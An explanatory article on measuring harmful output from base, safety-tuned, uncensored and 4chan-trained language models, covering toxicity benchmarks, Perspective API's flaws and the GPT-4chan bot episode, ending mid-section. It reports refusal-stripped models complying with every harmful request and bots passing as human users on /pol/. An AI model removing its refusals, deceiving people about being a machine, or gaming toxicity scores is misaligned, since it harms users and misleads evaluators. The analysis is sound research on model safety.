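# Harmful output from safety-tuned, base, uncensored and forum-trained language models

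## What is being compared?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Developers train it on enormous collections of web pages, books, code and conversation. Text from the web includes insults and threats, so the model can produce them too. Companies that offer chatbots therefore train the model a second time to answer questions and keep its answers civil. Some hobbyists undo this second round of training, or train a model on millions of posts from an anonymous forum to see what it produces.

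It is hard to measure how much these models differ in the harm they produce, partly because "the model" can mean two things. It can mean the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, or the whole product that a user types into, which includes other software that shapes what goes into the network and what comes out.

### Next-token prediction

The pieces of text are tokens: words, or fragments of words. For a text of T tokens the model supplies a probability for each token given all the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text:

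p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over the training text. To write, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a network with only this training a base model. It points out that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their writing styles and personality traits.

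The training objective does not reward civility. Suppose, as an invented example, that six out of ten posts that follow a certain taunt in the training text are insults. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives insults a probability of about 0.6. A model that gave them a probability of 0.1 would be more civil, but its average loss would be higher.

A base model's output therefore depends heavily on the text it is given. In the tests reported in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to toxic prompts with toxic text more than 98% of the time, but mostly continued harmless prompts with harmless text. Raw forum text contains a great deal of abuse. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) documents 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of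 the anonymous forum 4chan, including a large amount of hate speech and coded language.

A base model also does not routinely answer questions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) shows three continuations that DeepMind's base model Gopher produced when given only the question "What am I thinking?": a first-person story set in bed after midnight, something like a blog post, and a string of further existential questions. All three are reasonable guesses at what might follow such a line on a web page.

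### Five kinds of model

The usual labels describe what somebody did to the weights.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, but its training text is not necessarily a sample of the raw web. The developers of OLMo 1B, a small open model, rigorously filtered toxic content out of its training text. To study the effect of such content, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) had to add toxic Reddit documents back, as about 5% of the tokens in additional training. Recent base models may also have learned from the output of earlier chatbots, a possibility that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises for Llama and Mistral. Sometimes the base model is not available to test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) has a complete set of base and tuned pairs except for Phi-4, whose base model Microsoft withheld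 over safety concerns.

An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good answers, so it answers a request where a base model would continue the text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, that this extra stage is needed because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Two early instruction collections, FLAN and T0, consist of public language-processing tasks with an instruction attached to each, and training on them need not teach a model to decline anything. According to *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023), the instruction data behind Alpaca-LoRA, an early open assistant, contained nothing like a refusal to insult someone.

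A safety-tuned model has been trained to give fewer abusive replies and to decline harmful requests. Commercial developers usually combine this with helpfulness training. As Marks and colleagues describe it, developers reinforce helpful and accurate responses and discourage harmful ones in the same stage. They then release a single set of weights with a word like "Instruct" in its name, so comparing a base model with its Instruct version usually measures the combined effect of helpfulness and safety training.

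An uncensored model is an instruction-following model that was never trained to refuse or has had its refusals removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. These numbers are best read as estimates, because they count repositories that were found by keyword search and then sorted by another language model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) uses a broader definition, which includes models trained on toxic material to make them better at producing it. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates removing refusals from training on toxic material.

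An uncensored model is usually a tuned assistant that no longer refuses requests, rather than a base model. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, removed the refusals from several open assistants. Their version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused none of the harmful requests it was tested on, while the original refused 89%. It still followed instructions about as well as the original, scoring 70.0% rather than 70.9% on a test of checkable instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

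A forum-trained model has learned wholly or partly from unmoderated or lightly moderated forum posts. The best known is GPT-4chan, which combined the open model GPT-J with more than 130 million /pol/ posts, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts. The label gives the origin of some of the training text and leaves open what else happened to the weights. So it overlaps with all the others:

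- The 4chan text can be there from the beginning. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one trained on a general web corpus and one on the same corpus plus 4chan text. The second is a base model and a forum-trained model at once.
- It can come on top of a finished base model. A hobbyist, v2ray, in *GPT4chan Series Release*, describes models of 8 and 24 billion parameters that started from base models by Meta and Mistral. Their 4chan posts date mostly from 2023 and leave out /pol/, so even the shared name "GPT4chan" covers rather different reading matter.
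- It can arrive mixed with instruction data. The maker of *GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat* trained a Llama base model on 4chan posts and a standard set of assistant dialogues together.
- It can sit on an assistant that has already lost its refusals. SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) connects the good results of this family of joke-loving assistants with 4chan data, and the smaller sibling, on the hosting page Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), starts from an instruct model whose refusals someone had stripped out. That one is instruction-tuned, uncensored and apparently forum-trained.

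Two other experiments are closely related. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four tuned models, trained them further by next-token prediction on posts from X, and then briefly instruction-tuned them again with 5,000 examples. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also already an assistant, on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress and on posts from the Reddit forum Change My View. Both experiments bear on 4chan models only by analogy, because X is not a forum and Change My View is strictly moderated.

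### Two kinds of harm

"Harmful output" covers both toxic language and harmful compliance, and either can occur without the other. Toxic language is abusive wording, such as telling someone who asks for an opinion on a haircut that only an idiot would have paid for it. Harmful compliance is giving the help that a harmful request asks for, whatever the wording, such as writing a fake doctor's note for someone who wants a week off work. A check for bad language would not flag the note if it were politely worded.

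Researchers measure toxic language and compliance with harmful requests differently. Churina and Jaidka ran their models' arguments through Perspective API, a classifier from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Zhao and Dong put 100 misuse requests to each model and counted refusals. A model that complied politely with all 100 would do as badly on the second test as one that complied in foul language. The two harms overlap when the request is itself for abuse, and the 100 requests include a category for harassment and discrimination. With other requests, either harm can occur without the other, since a model can also refuse rudely.

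Forum-trained models raise concern mainly because of their language, and uncensored models mainly because they comply with harmful requests. A drop in refusals from 89% to zero is not, by itself, evidence that a model has become more abusive in ordinary conversation.

### The deployment wrapper

An operator can change a model's behaviour in minutes without altering its weights. The deployment wrapper is everything outside the weights that shapes the output, and it has five main parts.

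- The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. The Gopher team wrote one that described a conversational partner and included the instruction "to be respectful, polite, and inclusive". Without it, the larger Gopher models continued text more toxically than the smaller ones. With it, that trend disappeared, according to *Scaling Language Models*, although the weights were the same.
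- The chat template is the set of fixed markers that separate the operator's text from the user's and the assistant's. In the Llama 3 template, each turn opens with a header that names the role and closes with an end marker. Researchers can switch the template off and leave the weights alone, which separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format. *As a Language Model* (2026) applies this method to the way models refer to themselves.
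- Retrieved text is material, such as search results, that software pastes into the input. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), some small tuned models with access to Wikipedia or the web refused bias-related requests even less often than uncensored versions of the same models without that access.
- Sampling settings govern the draw of each token. The network gives token i a score zᵢ, and software makes its probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature nearly always picks the front-runner, while a high one lets rarer tokens through, rude ones included. The number of draws matters as well. If each reply has a 2% chance of being abusive, 25 independent replies contain at least one abusive reply with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.
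- Filters check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Some work during generation and block particular words, one of the older methods that Ouyang and colleagues list. The weights stay as they were, and for this reason 10a Labs counts the removal of trained-in refusals as uncensoring and leaves external filters out. Filtering can also be left to whoever runs the model: v2ray tells users to moderate what the GPT4chan models write before they post it online.

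### One sentence in three set-ups

The replies in the following example are plausible guesses, not experimental results. The example uses the sentence "People who put pineapple on pizza should not be allowed to vote."

In the first set-up, a base model receives that sentence as bare text, with nothing to mark it as a user's message, and continues it as a document. The sentence looks like a forum post, so the model may write a reply that agrees and adds a ban on holding a passport, or one that calls the writer a moron. The sentence could equally be the opening of a humorous newspaper column. A forum-style post number above it makes the insulting reply more likely, while a columnist's byline would make it less likely. Ten runs of the model would probably produce several kinds of document.

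In the second set-up, a tuned model receives the sentence through its chat template. Software places the sentence inside the user's turn and then opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply, perhaps a joke about the topping and a remark that the right to vote does not depend on it. Both the weights and the format have changed since the first set-up, and the two outputs alone cannot show which change caused the difference. It would help to run the tuned weights on the bare sentence, and the base weights on the same sentence inside a written-out dialogue between a user and an assistant. The second run is important because, as Marks and colleagues note, a base model given such a dialogue already works as a rudimentary assistant.

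In the third set-up, the tuned model keeps its template and gains a system prompt and an output filter. The operator's prompt casts the model as a patient civics tutor for schoolchildren, so its draft reply explains who may vote and why, and the filter passes it. If the operator casts the model as an insult comic instead, the same weights may produce a draft that calls the user a barbarian. Depending on its threshold, the filter may block that draft and show the user a stock apology. Someone who records only what appears on the screen will then classify the model as polite.

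The first and third of these results come from setups with different weights, templates, system prompts and filters, so a reader can't tell from the two outputs which of the four differences removed the word "moron".

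## How is toxic output measured, and what do the scores miss?

To find out which part of a set-up removes insults, researchers have to count them in a very large number of outputs. A full run of the standard test produces 2.5 million short texts per model, too many for people to read, so researchers score them with a classifier. A published toxicity score therefore depends on the prompts, the number of continuations per prompt and the classifier, as well as on the model.

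### The standard test

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built the test that most later work copies. They used Perspective API to score sentences from a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are fairly rare even online, and a random sample would have contained few, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1), for a total of 100,000.

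They then cut each sentence in half. The first half, about twelve tokens long on average, is the prompt. The model writes 25 randomly sampled continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective scores each one without the prompt. Half of the full sentences had scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, because the abuse usually sits in one half of a sentence. Researchers report results for these toxic prompts separately from the other 77,000 or so. Some harmless prompts also led every tested model to produce abuse, including some that broke off after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

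Two numbers summarize the results. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of continuation j of prompt i, with N prompts and k continuations of each:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.7. That prompt contributes 0.7 to the first average and 1 to the second. Some benchmarks also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. For this prompt, that share is 1/25, or 4%.

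The original results for two OpenAI base models were as follows.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

These figures are old and describe models without any safety tuning. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2 but scored almost equally badly.

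### One draw and twenty-five draws

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. If each continuation is independently toxic with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, as in the earlier example of abusive replies. It reaches one half when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or about 2.7%, so a model can get a toxicity probability of 0.5 even when more than 97% of its continuations are clean.

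| Chance that one continuation is toxic | At least one toxic in 5 | At least one toxic in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 2.7% | 13% | 50% |
| 4.2% | 19% | 66% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that p is the same for every prompt. Independence is a fair assumption if the software draws each continuation afresh, but it does not always do so. HELM, a large public benchmark of language models, takes five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, noticed that HELM's default sampling settings could make some models write the same text five times, which provides no more information than one draw.

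The assumption of equal p is much less realistic. If 5% of prompts lead to abuse every time and the rest never do, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation is 5%, whether each prompt gets one draw or 25. If every prompt instead has a 5% chance of abuse on each draw, the share is still 5% with one draw but rises to 72% with 25. For any average rate, toxicity probability is highest when p is the same for every prompt. GPT-2's 0.48 on non-toxic prompts therefore implies that at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic, and the true share could be much higher.

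*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reran the small GPT-2 with a single continuation per prompt and found that 4.2% were toxic. The original score for the same model was 48%, but that was the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws. Depending on how unevenly the risk is spread over the prompts, a one-draw rate of 4.2% is compatible with any 25-draw figure between 4.2% and 66%. The replication also used a subset of the prompts and a later version of Perspective, so it cannot be used to check the original figure.

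Uneven sampling may have affected a ranking in the original paper. Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, and it was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for further training on non-toxic text, which had 25 draws. By the formula above, PPLM's figure could have risen to as much as 0.37 with 25 draws. PPLM may still have been the better method, but we can't tell from these two figures. The toxic fraction would have been a safer basis for comparison, because its expected value does not depend on the number of draws.

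### Toxic prompts and model size

The choice of prompts can also change the result. In *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher team ran a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts set through a family of models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The larger models' higher toxicity depended on the prompt. As the prompts became more toxic, the toxicity of the continuations rose faster in larger models than in smaller ones, although this effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

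When the same models wrote without a prompt, their toxicity was low, slightly below that of their training text, and did not rise with size. The larger models were evidently better at imitating the style of a prompt, including a toxic one. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) reports that a later multilingual test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, also found more toxicity in the larger models of a family. That result fits the same explanation but can't confirm it, because it averages over toxic and harmless prompts.

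A high score on toxic prompts mostly reflects how faithfully a model continues abuse already in the prompt. It is weak evidence of how the model would answer an ordinary question, such as how to boil an egg. An average over the whole prompt set is even harder to interpret, because the proportion of toxic prompts depends on how the set was built, not on what people normally type.

### ToxiGen and abuse without swear words

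RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentences that people wrote. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements, about half of them meant to be toxic and half harmless. The statements concern 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities. The team collected example sentences for each group, showed GPT-3 a handful at a time, and kept the similar sentence it wrote next. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used a classifier during generation to steer GPT-3 towards wording that the classifier would get wrong.

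About 98% of the statements in ToxiGen contain no profanity or slurs. They are supposed to demean a group through stereotype and insinuation while sounding reasonable. The two classifiers that the team tested, HateBERT and one based on the open language model RoBERTa, could barely detect this, and both had an AUC of 0.57 on the human-checked part of the data. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. After further training on ToxiGen, the two reached 0.96 and 0.93, which suggests that their earlier training data contained too little abuse of this kind.

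The labels are open to dispute because they record what the team asked GPT-3 to write, which was not always what it wrote. In a small check of statements that GPT-3 wrote from toxic examples, human raters judged only 68% to be toxic when the classifier had not steered the output, and 40% when it had.

Researchers also try to provoke models by giving them ToxiGen prompts to continue. Surana and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-2 that they steered away from abuse using DExperts, a method that raises the probability of tokens favoured by a model trained on clean comments and lowers that of tokens favoured by a model trained on toxic ones. They report that 98.5% of the continuations were safe. But they graded them with Perspective, which is weak on implicit hate, so the remaining 1.5% includes only the continuations that Perspective flagged. The two steering models were also trained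 on comments from a dataset by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, so the test somewhat favoured the method.

### What the classifiers count as toxic

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. To build Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, it had people label comments and trained a network to predict their labels. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They found that the labelling instructions let people mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, although the definition requires both.

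The resulting score is a probability and does not measure severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, a 2025 study of posts about immigration on X, gave this as its main reason for not using Perspective. A classifier could correctly give 0.95 to a mild but unmistakable insult and 0.6 to an obliquely worded death threat. Expected maximum toxicity therefore reflects the continuation that the classifier is most confident is toxic, which may not be the most severe.

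Gehman and colleagues took the toxicity score at face value as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that half the comments in Jigsaw's calibration set were toxic. If only 3% of a model's outputs were toxic and nothing else differed from Jigsaw's set, only about 3% of the outputs that score 0.5 would be toxic, and about 22% of those that score 0.9. The scores can still help rank two models, but this is a reason to distrust claims that a given percentage of outputs "were toxic".

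Many studies use a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa instead of Perspective. RoBERTa can't classify hate speech until researchers train it further on labelled examples, so what it detects depends on what the labellers counted as hate. Hate speech is usually a narrower category than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as targeting people for a protected characteristic such as religion, and toxicity as rudeness of any kind. "You are a moron" is toxic but is not hate speech. A polite paragraph arguing that one religion's followers should lose the vote is hate speech, but Perspective may well give it a low score. Two studies that use these different classifiers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if neither contains a mistake.

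### Known errors

Perspective does well on ordinary comments, with a reported AUC of 0.97. It seems to do worse on machine-written text. When Gehman and colleagues judged samples themselves, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. Although these samples are small, an error rate near one in five would matter a great deal in a test where the true rate of abuse may be 3%.

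Many of the errors come from a reliance on particular words. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short examples to test Perspective for this. A blackmailer's offer to keep a secret as long as the victim obeys scored 0.12 for toxicity, while an admiring remark that it was "freaking crazy" how somebody had surfed a 40-foot wave scored 0.67. Perspective rated all 18 of their harmless examples with swear words as toxic. The test was deliberately unfair. The researchers kept most of the examples because Perspective got them wrong, and they supplied the "human" ratings themselves, so the results are good evidence that these errors occur, but not of how common they are. On 1,000 tweets from an independent hate-speech benchmark, Perspective did only slightly worse than GPT-3 given a few examples in its prompt.

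Other errors depend on who is speaking or being spoken about. Hartmann and colleagues collect tests in which Perspective gave high toxicity scores to African-American English, to slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, and, in an early version, to the sentence "I am a gay man". Perspective also scores languages inconsistently, giving an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A developer could lower a model's toxicity score by training it never to mention gay people, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

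Toxicity scoring also misses implicit and coded hate. One of the studies in the review found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. This makes a model trained on 4chan posts hard to measure, because the board's users swear in jest and also hide their hatred in code words. The swearing makes the score too high and the code words make it too low, and nobody can tell from the total how far the two errors cancel.

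Perspective also scores text without its context, so "Yes, every one of them should" gets the same score after a question about eating vegetables as after one about deporting a minority. According to work that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it also ignores everything after the first 501 characters. This doesn't matter for 20-token continuations, but chatbot replies often run to several paragraphs, and one that began politely and turned vicious in the third paragraph could pass as clean.

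Finally, Perspective has changed over time, often without notice. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts set in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were improvements. For example, the score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

When a toxicity classifier is updated, its new scores can't be compared with old ones, even if the new scores are more accurate. Rescoring the stored outputs of the 37 models on HELM changed the toxic fraction for 13 of them and moved 24 in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. Classifier changes also lowered the published expected maximum toxicity of one recent detoxification method from 33.2% to 23.6% in a few months. So a 2026 model that scores lower than GPT-2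 did in 2020 may be less toxic, or the classifier may have become more lenient. The only way to tell is to rescore both sets of outputs with the same version of the classifier.

### After Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to score new text with Perspective. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that it will not help users migrate. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this sort. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later classifiers can still be compared with it on those texts.

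Although some researchers have moved away from Perspective, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* still used it in January 2026, as did *SGM* (2025), which tested a way to reduce abusive output from models that handle both images and text. Of the other ready-made tools, Detoxify is open, but its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and, as with Perspective, the company can replace the model without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that check text against a written policy, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

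The other replacement is a general language model instructed to grade text, in which case the prompt defines toxicity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) prints one such prompt, which lists six categories and specifies a single-digit reply. One category is obscenity, including plain profanity, so even a swear word used to express delight counts as toxic. Deleting that line would lower the toxicity figure for the same outputs.

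*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* compared two such judges with human raters. The ratings of a small OpenAI model had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings, and those of a small open model from Google had a correlation of 0.72. The study used the Google model because it cost about a tenth as much. A correlation of 0.77 leaves some 40% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained, which may be tolerable for a trend over millions of posts but is a lot when two models differ by a few percentage points. Purpose-trained toxicity classifiers, the older kind of tool, are not obviously better. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared one with several language-model judges in nine languages, and the classifier beat all of them only in Chinese.

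A language model used as a judge can also end up scoring its own answers. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective because an outside service might change or disappear, and instead used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which was also one of the four models under test. If Claude Haiku fails to recognise some kind of insult, it may both write such insults and fail to mark them down. The team also reached it through Anthropic's servers, so they still depend on an outside service that might change or disappear. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else open classifiers with a fixed version number, and ask anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompt. That seems right to me as a minimum, and few current toxicity figures meet it.

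### Refusals and polite help

Toxicity scores may not distinguish a polite refusal from a politely worded threat. Perspective, for example, gave blackmail a score of 0.12. If a landlord asked for a message to frighten a tenant into moving out, one model might politely decline, while another might write a calm, friendly note about the accidents that tend to happen to people who stay. Both replies would probably get low scores.

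A refusal scores as non-toxic because its wording is polite, whether or not the model should have refused. A model that refused every request would get a nearly perfect toxicity score, as would one that gave polite but irrelevant answers. When a tuned model scores lower than its base model, some of the drop may therefore come from refusals and some from civil answers, which are very different for a user. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective tends to flag counterspeech, so a refusal that quotes a slur to explain what is wrong with it could score as abuse.

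A toxicity score does not measure harmful compliance, yet Hartmann and colleagues found papers that aimed to study the safety of language models but reported only a toxicity score, without mentioning that toxicity and harmful compliance differ. A better classifier of the same kind would not solve this, because whether a reply complies with a harmful request depends on the request, and the classifier scores only the reply. "Mix the two in equal parts and leave them overnight in a closed jar" could be good advice for a sourdough starter or the last step in making a poison, and its toxicity score would be the same in both cases.

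## What do models trained on raw forum text produce?

The main worry about forum-trained models is their language, so toxicity is the obvious thing to score, despite the faults of such scores. Researchers have scored individual posts in the best-known forum corpus, but the public evidence on the models themselves is mostly anecdotes, news reports and tests of other things, such as general knowledge.

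### The /pol/ corpus

*Raiders of the Lost Kek* presents a corpus of about 3.4 million threads from 4chan's /pol/ board, with an average of 40 posts each. 4chan deletes threads about a week after they drop off the board, so the collection software checked /pol/ every five minutes and saved a full copy of each thread once it was no longer active. /pol/ has very little moderation, but volunteer moderators, known as janitors, can delete threads. About 6% of threads disappeared before the software could copy them, apparently because janitors had removed them for breaking the rules, so the corpus may be missing some of the worst threads.

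In January 2020 the team ran every post that contained text through Perspective API. Of these posts, 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 35% for insults, 33% for profanity, and 27% for severe toxicity, a separate score that is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

By this measure, 63% of posts on /pol/ are not toxic. Some of these are presumably hateful in coded ways that Perspective misses, but many must be ordinary remarks, because people also go there to argue about elections and the news.

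The 37% figure is a rough guide to what a model trained on this text would produce. If a model imitated the corpus perfectly and wrote posts from scratch, the same classifier would rate 37% of them toxic. Its toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 independent posts is toxic, would be 1 − 0.63²⁵, or more than 99.99%, even though most of its posts would be rated non-toxic.

### GPT-4chan

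In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he had trained on the /pol/ corpus. He started from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass through the data, according to *GPT-4chan*, the model card (documentation page) he published with the model's weights. In it, Kilcher gave the intended use as reproducing text according to the distribution of the training data, and warned that the model was very likely to produce racism, sexism and antisemitism, among other things.

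He also proposed using it to detect toxic text. For a text x, one can compute

log p_GPT-4chan(x) − log p_GPT-J(x)

A large positive value means training on /pol/ made the text much more probable, so the text presumably resembles a /pol/ post. Kilcher called his first results promising but gave no figures. A weakness of the method is that harmless board slang would also raise the value.

Most of what is known about the model's output comes from people who tried it on Kilcher's website. In the comments on *This is the worst AI ever*, his Reddit announcement, one user reported typing only "hi" and getting a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans that included slurs. Another typed "hi" and got a post about going to an anti-immigration protest in a mask. In reply to "Hello", the model described itself as a proud white nationalist. But "The meaning of life" produced a paragraph about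 finding happiness and learning from misfortune, with one swear word.

In *Decision to Post*, the Hugging Face user KCramer described a slightly more systematic test with four harmless tweets as prompts. Three of the four produced what KCramer called "off the rails" content. One reply was only a racial slur, and a sentence about climate change turned into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Neither set of results is enough to estimate how often the model produces harmful text. People who try a notorious model are more likely to report shocking replies, and three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%. The replies to greetings are still informative because "hi" contains no abuse to imitate, and the base models discussed earlier mostly continued harmless prompts with harmless text. After the extra training, the model seems to have usually continued prompts as if they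 were part of a /pol/ thread. The website may have contributed by presenting the greeting as the opening of a thread.

### The bots on /pol/

Kilcher then connected the model to /pol/. The Next Web reported that he began with one bot, which replied to threads under a Seychelles flag. The board shows a flag for the country each post appears to come from, and users soon noticed the large number of posts from the Seychelles. Some suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of agents.

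Kilcher ran the bot for 48 hours before switching it off. On the second day he also ran nine others, which most users did not notice. By his count, the ten bots wrote over 15,000 posts that day, about one a minute each, and accounted for more than 10% of everything posted on the board. That share is plausible, because The Next Web put /pol/'s usual traffic at around 150,000 posts a day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day before retiring them. In total, they wrote more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

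The bots' most obvious mistake was posting many empty replies. Real users also post replies without text, but they usually attach a picture, which the bots could not do. The mistake probably came from the training data, in which 2.3% of posts have no text. At that rate, 30,000 posts would include about 700 empty ones. The data contained only text, so a picture posted without a caption appeared as an empty post, and a model imitating the data would sometimes post nothing.

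Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, described the bots' output as "over 30k vile comments". That is almost certainly too high, if only because some of the posts were empty. KCramer guessed 20,000 by extrapolating from the result of the four tweets. If the bots' posts had scored like the corpus, about 11,000 of them would have been above 0.5 on Perspective. All three figures are guesses, although the posts could have been scored, and even the lowest suggests that the exercise was not harmless.

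### The argument over the model

Kilcher had uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which at first decided to host them on two conditions. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, explained in the discussion KCramer had started that the card and video had to warn about the model's limitations, and the box for trying the model on its page had to be disabled. He thought it was useful to see how a model trained on such data behaved, but he called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate".

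Hugging Face was already working on a way to "gate" models by requiring users to request access. The feature was not ready when Kilcher asked about releasing the model, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022). On 7 June the company rushed out a first version, and soon afterwards disabled access to the model altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it.

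Critics objected to the bots and to offering the model's weights for download. Oakden-Rayner, who is also a medical doctor, regarded the bots as an experiment on human subjects, many of them teenagers, without their knowledge or consent. She argued that no research ethics board would have approved it. She proposed sharing the weights through the system that medical researchers use for sensitive patient data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access.

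Kilcher called the episode a prank. He told The Verge, a technology news site, that people on /pol/ expect both bots and very bad language, and that the bots had little effect on them beyond making them wonder about the Seychelles. On the download, he asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm someone could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He added that he had not released the bots' code.

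Kilcher's reply about the download has some force, since anyone could already obtain GPT-J and the corpus, and a base model given a few abusive posts will readily write more. But Kurenkov answered that GPT-4chan reduced the work of automating harassment. People no longer had to train a model or find prompts that reliably produced abuse, and the project had taken Kilcher about three months. Kurenkov also thought it absurd to demand a documented case of harm within days of the release. Kilcher therefore showed that the model added no entirely new capability, but not that releasing it was harmless.

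The defence of the bots is less convincing. People do not agree to receive 30,000 more posts from a machine just by reading a forum full of abuse. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, also pointed out that the bots had reinforced opinions already common there, though nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind. After Oakden-Rayner criticised the project, she received a stream of transphobic messages, which Kilcher condemned.

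### The claim of greater truthfulness

Kilcher also said in the video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model", as Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. He based this claim on TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3.

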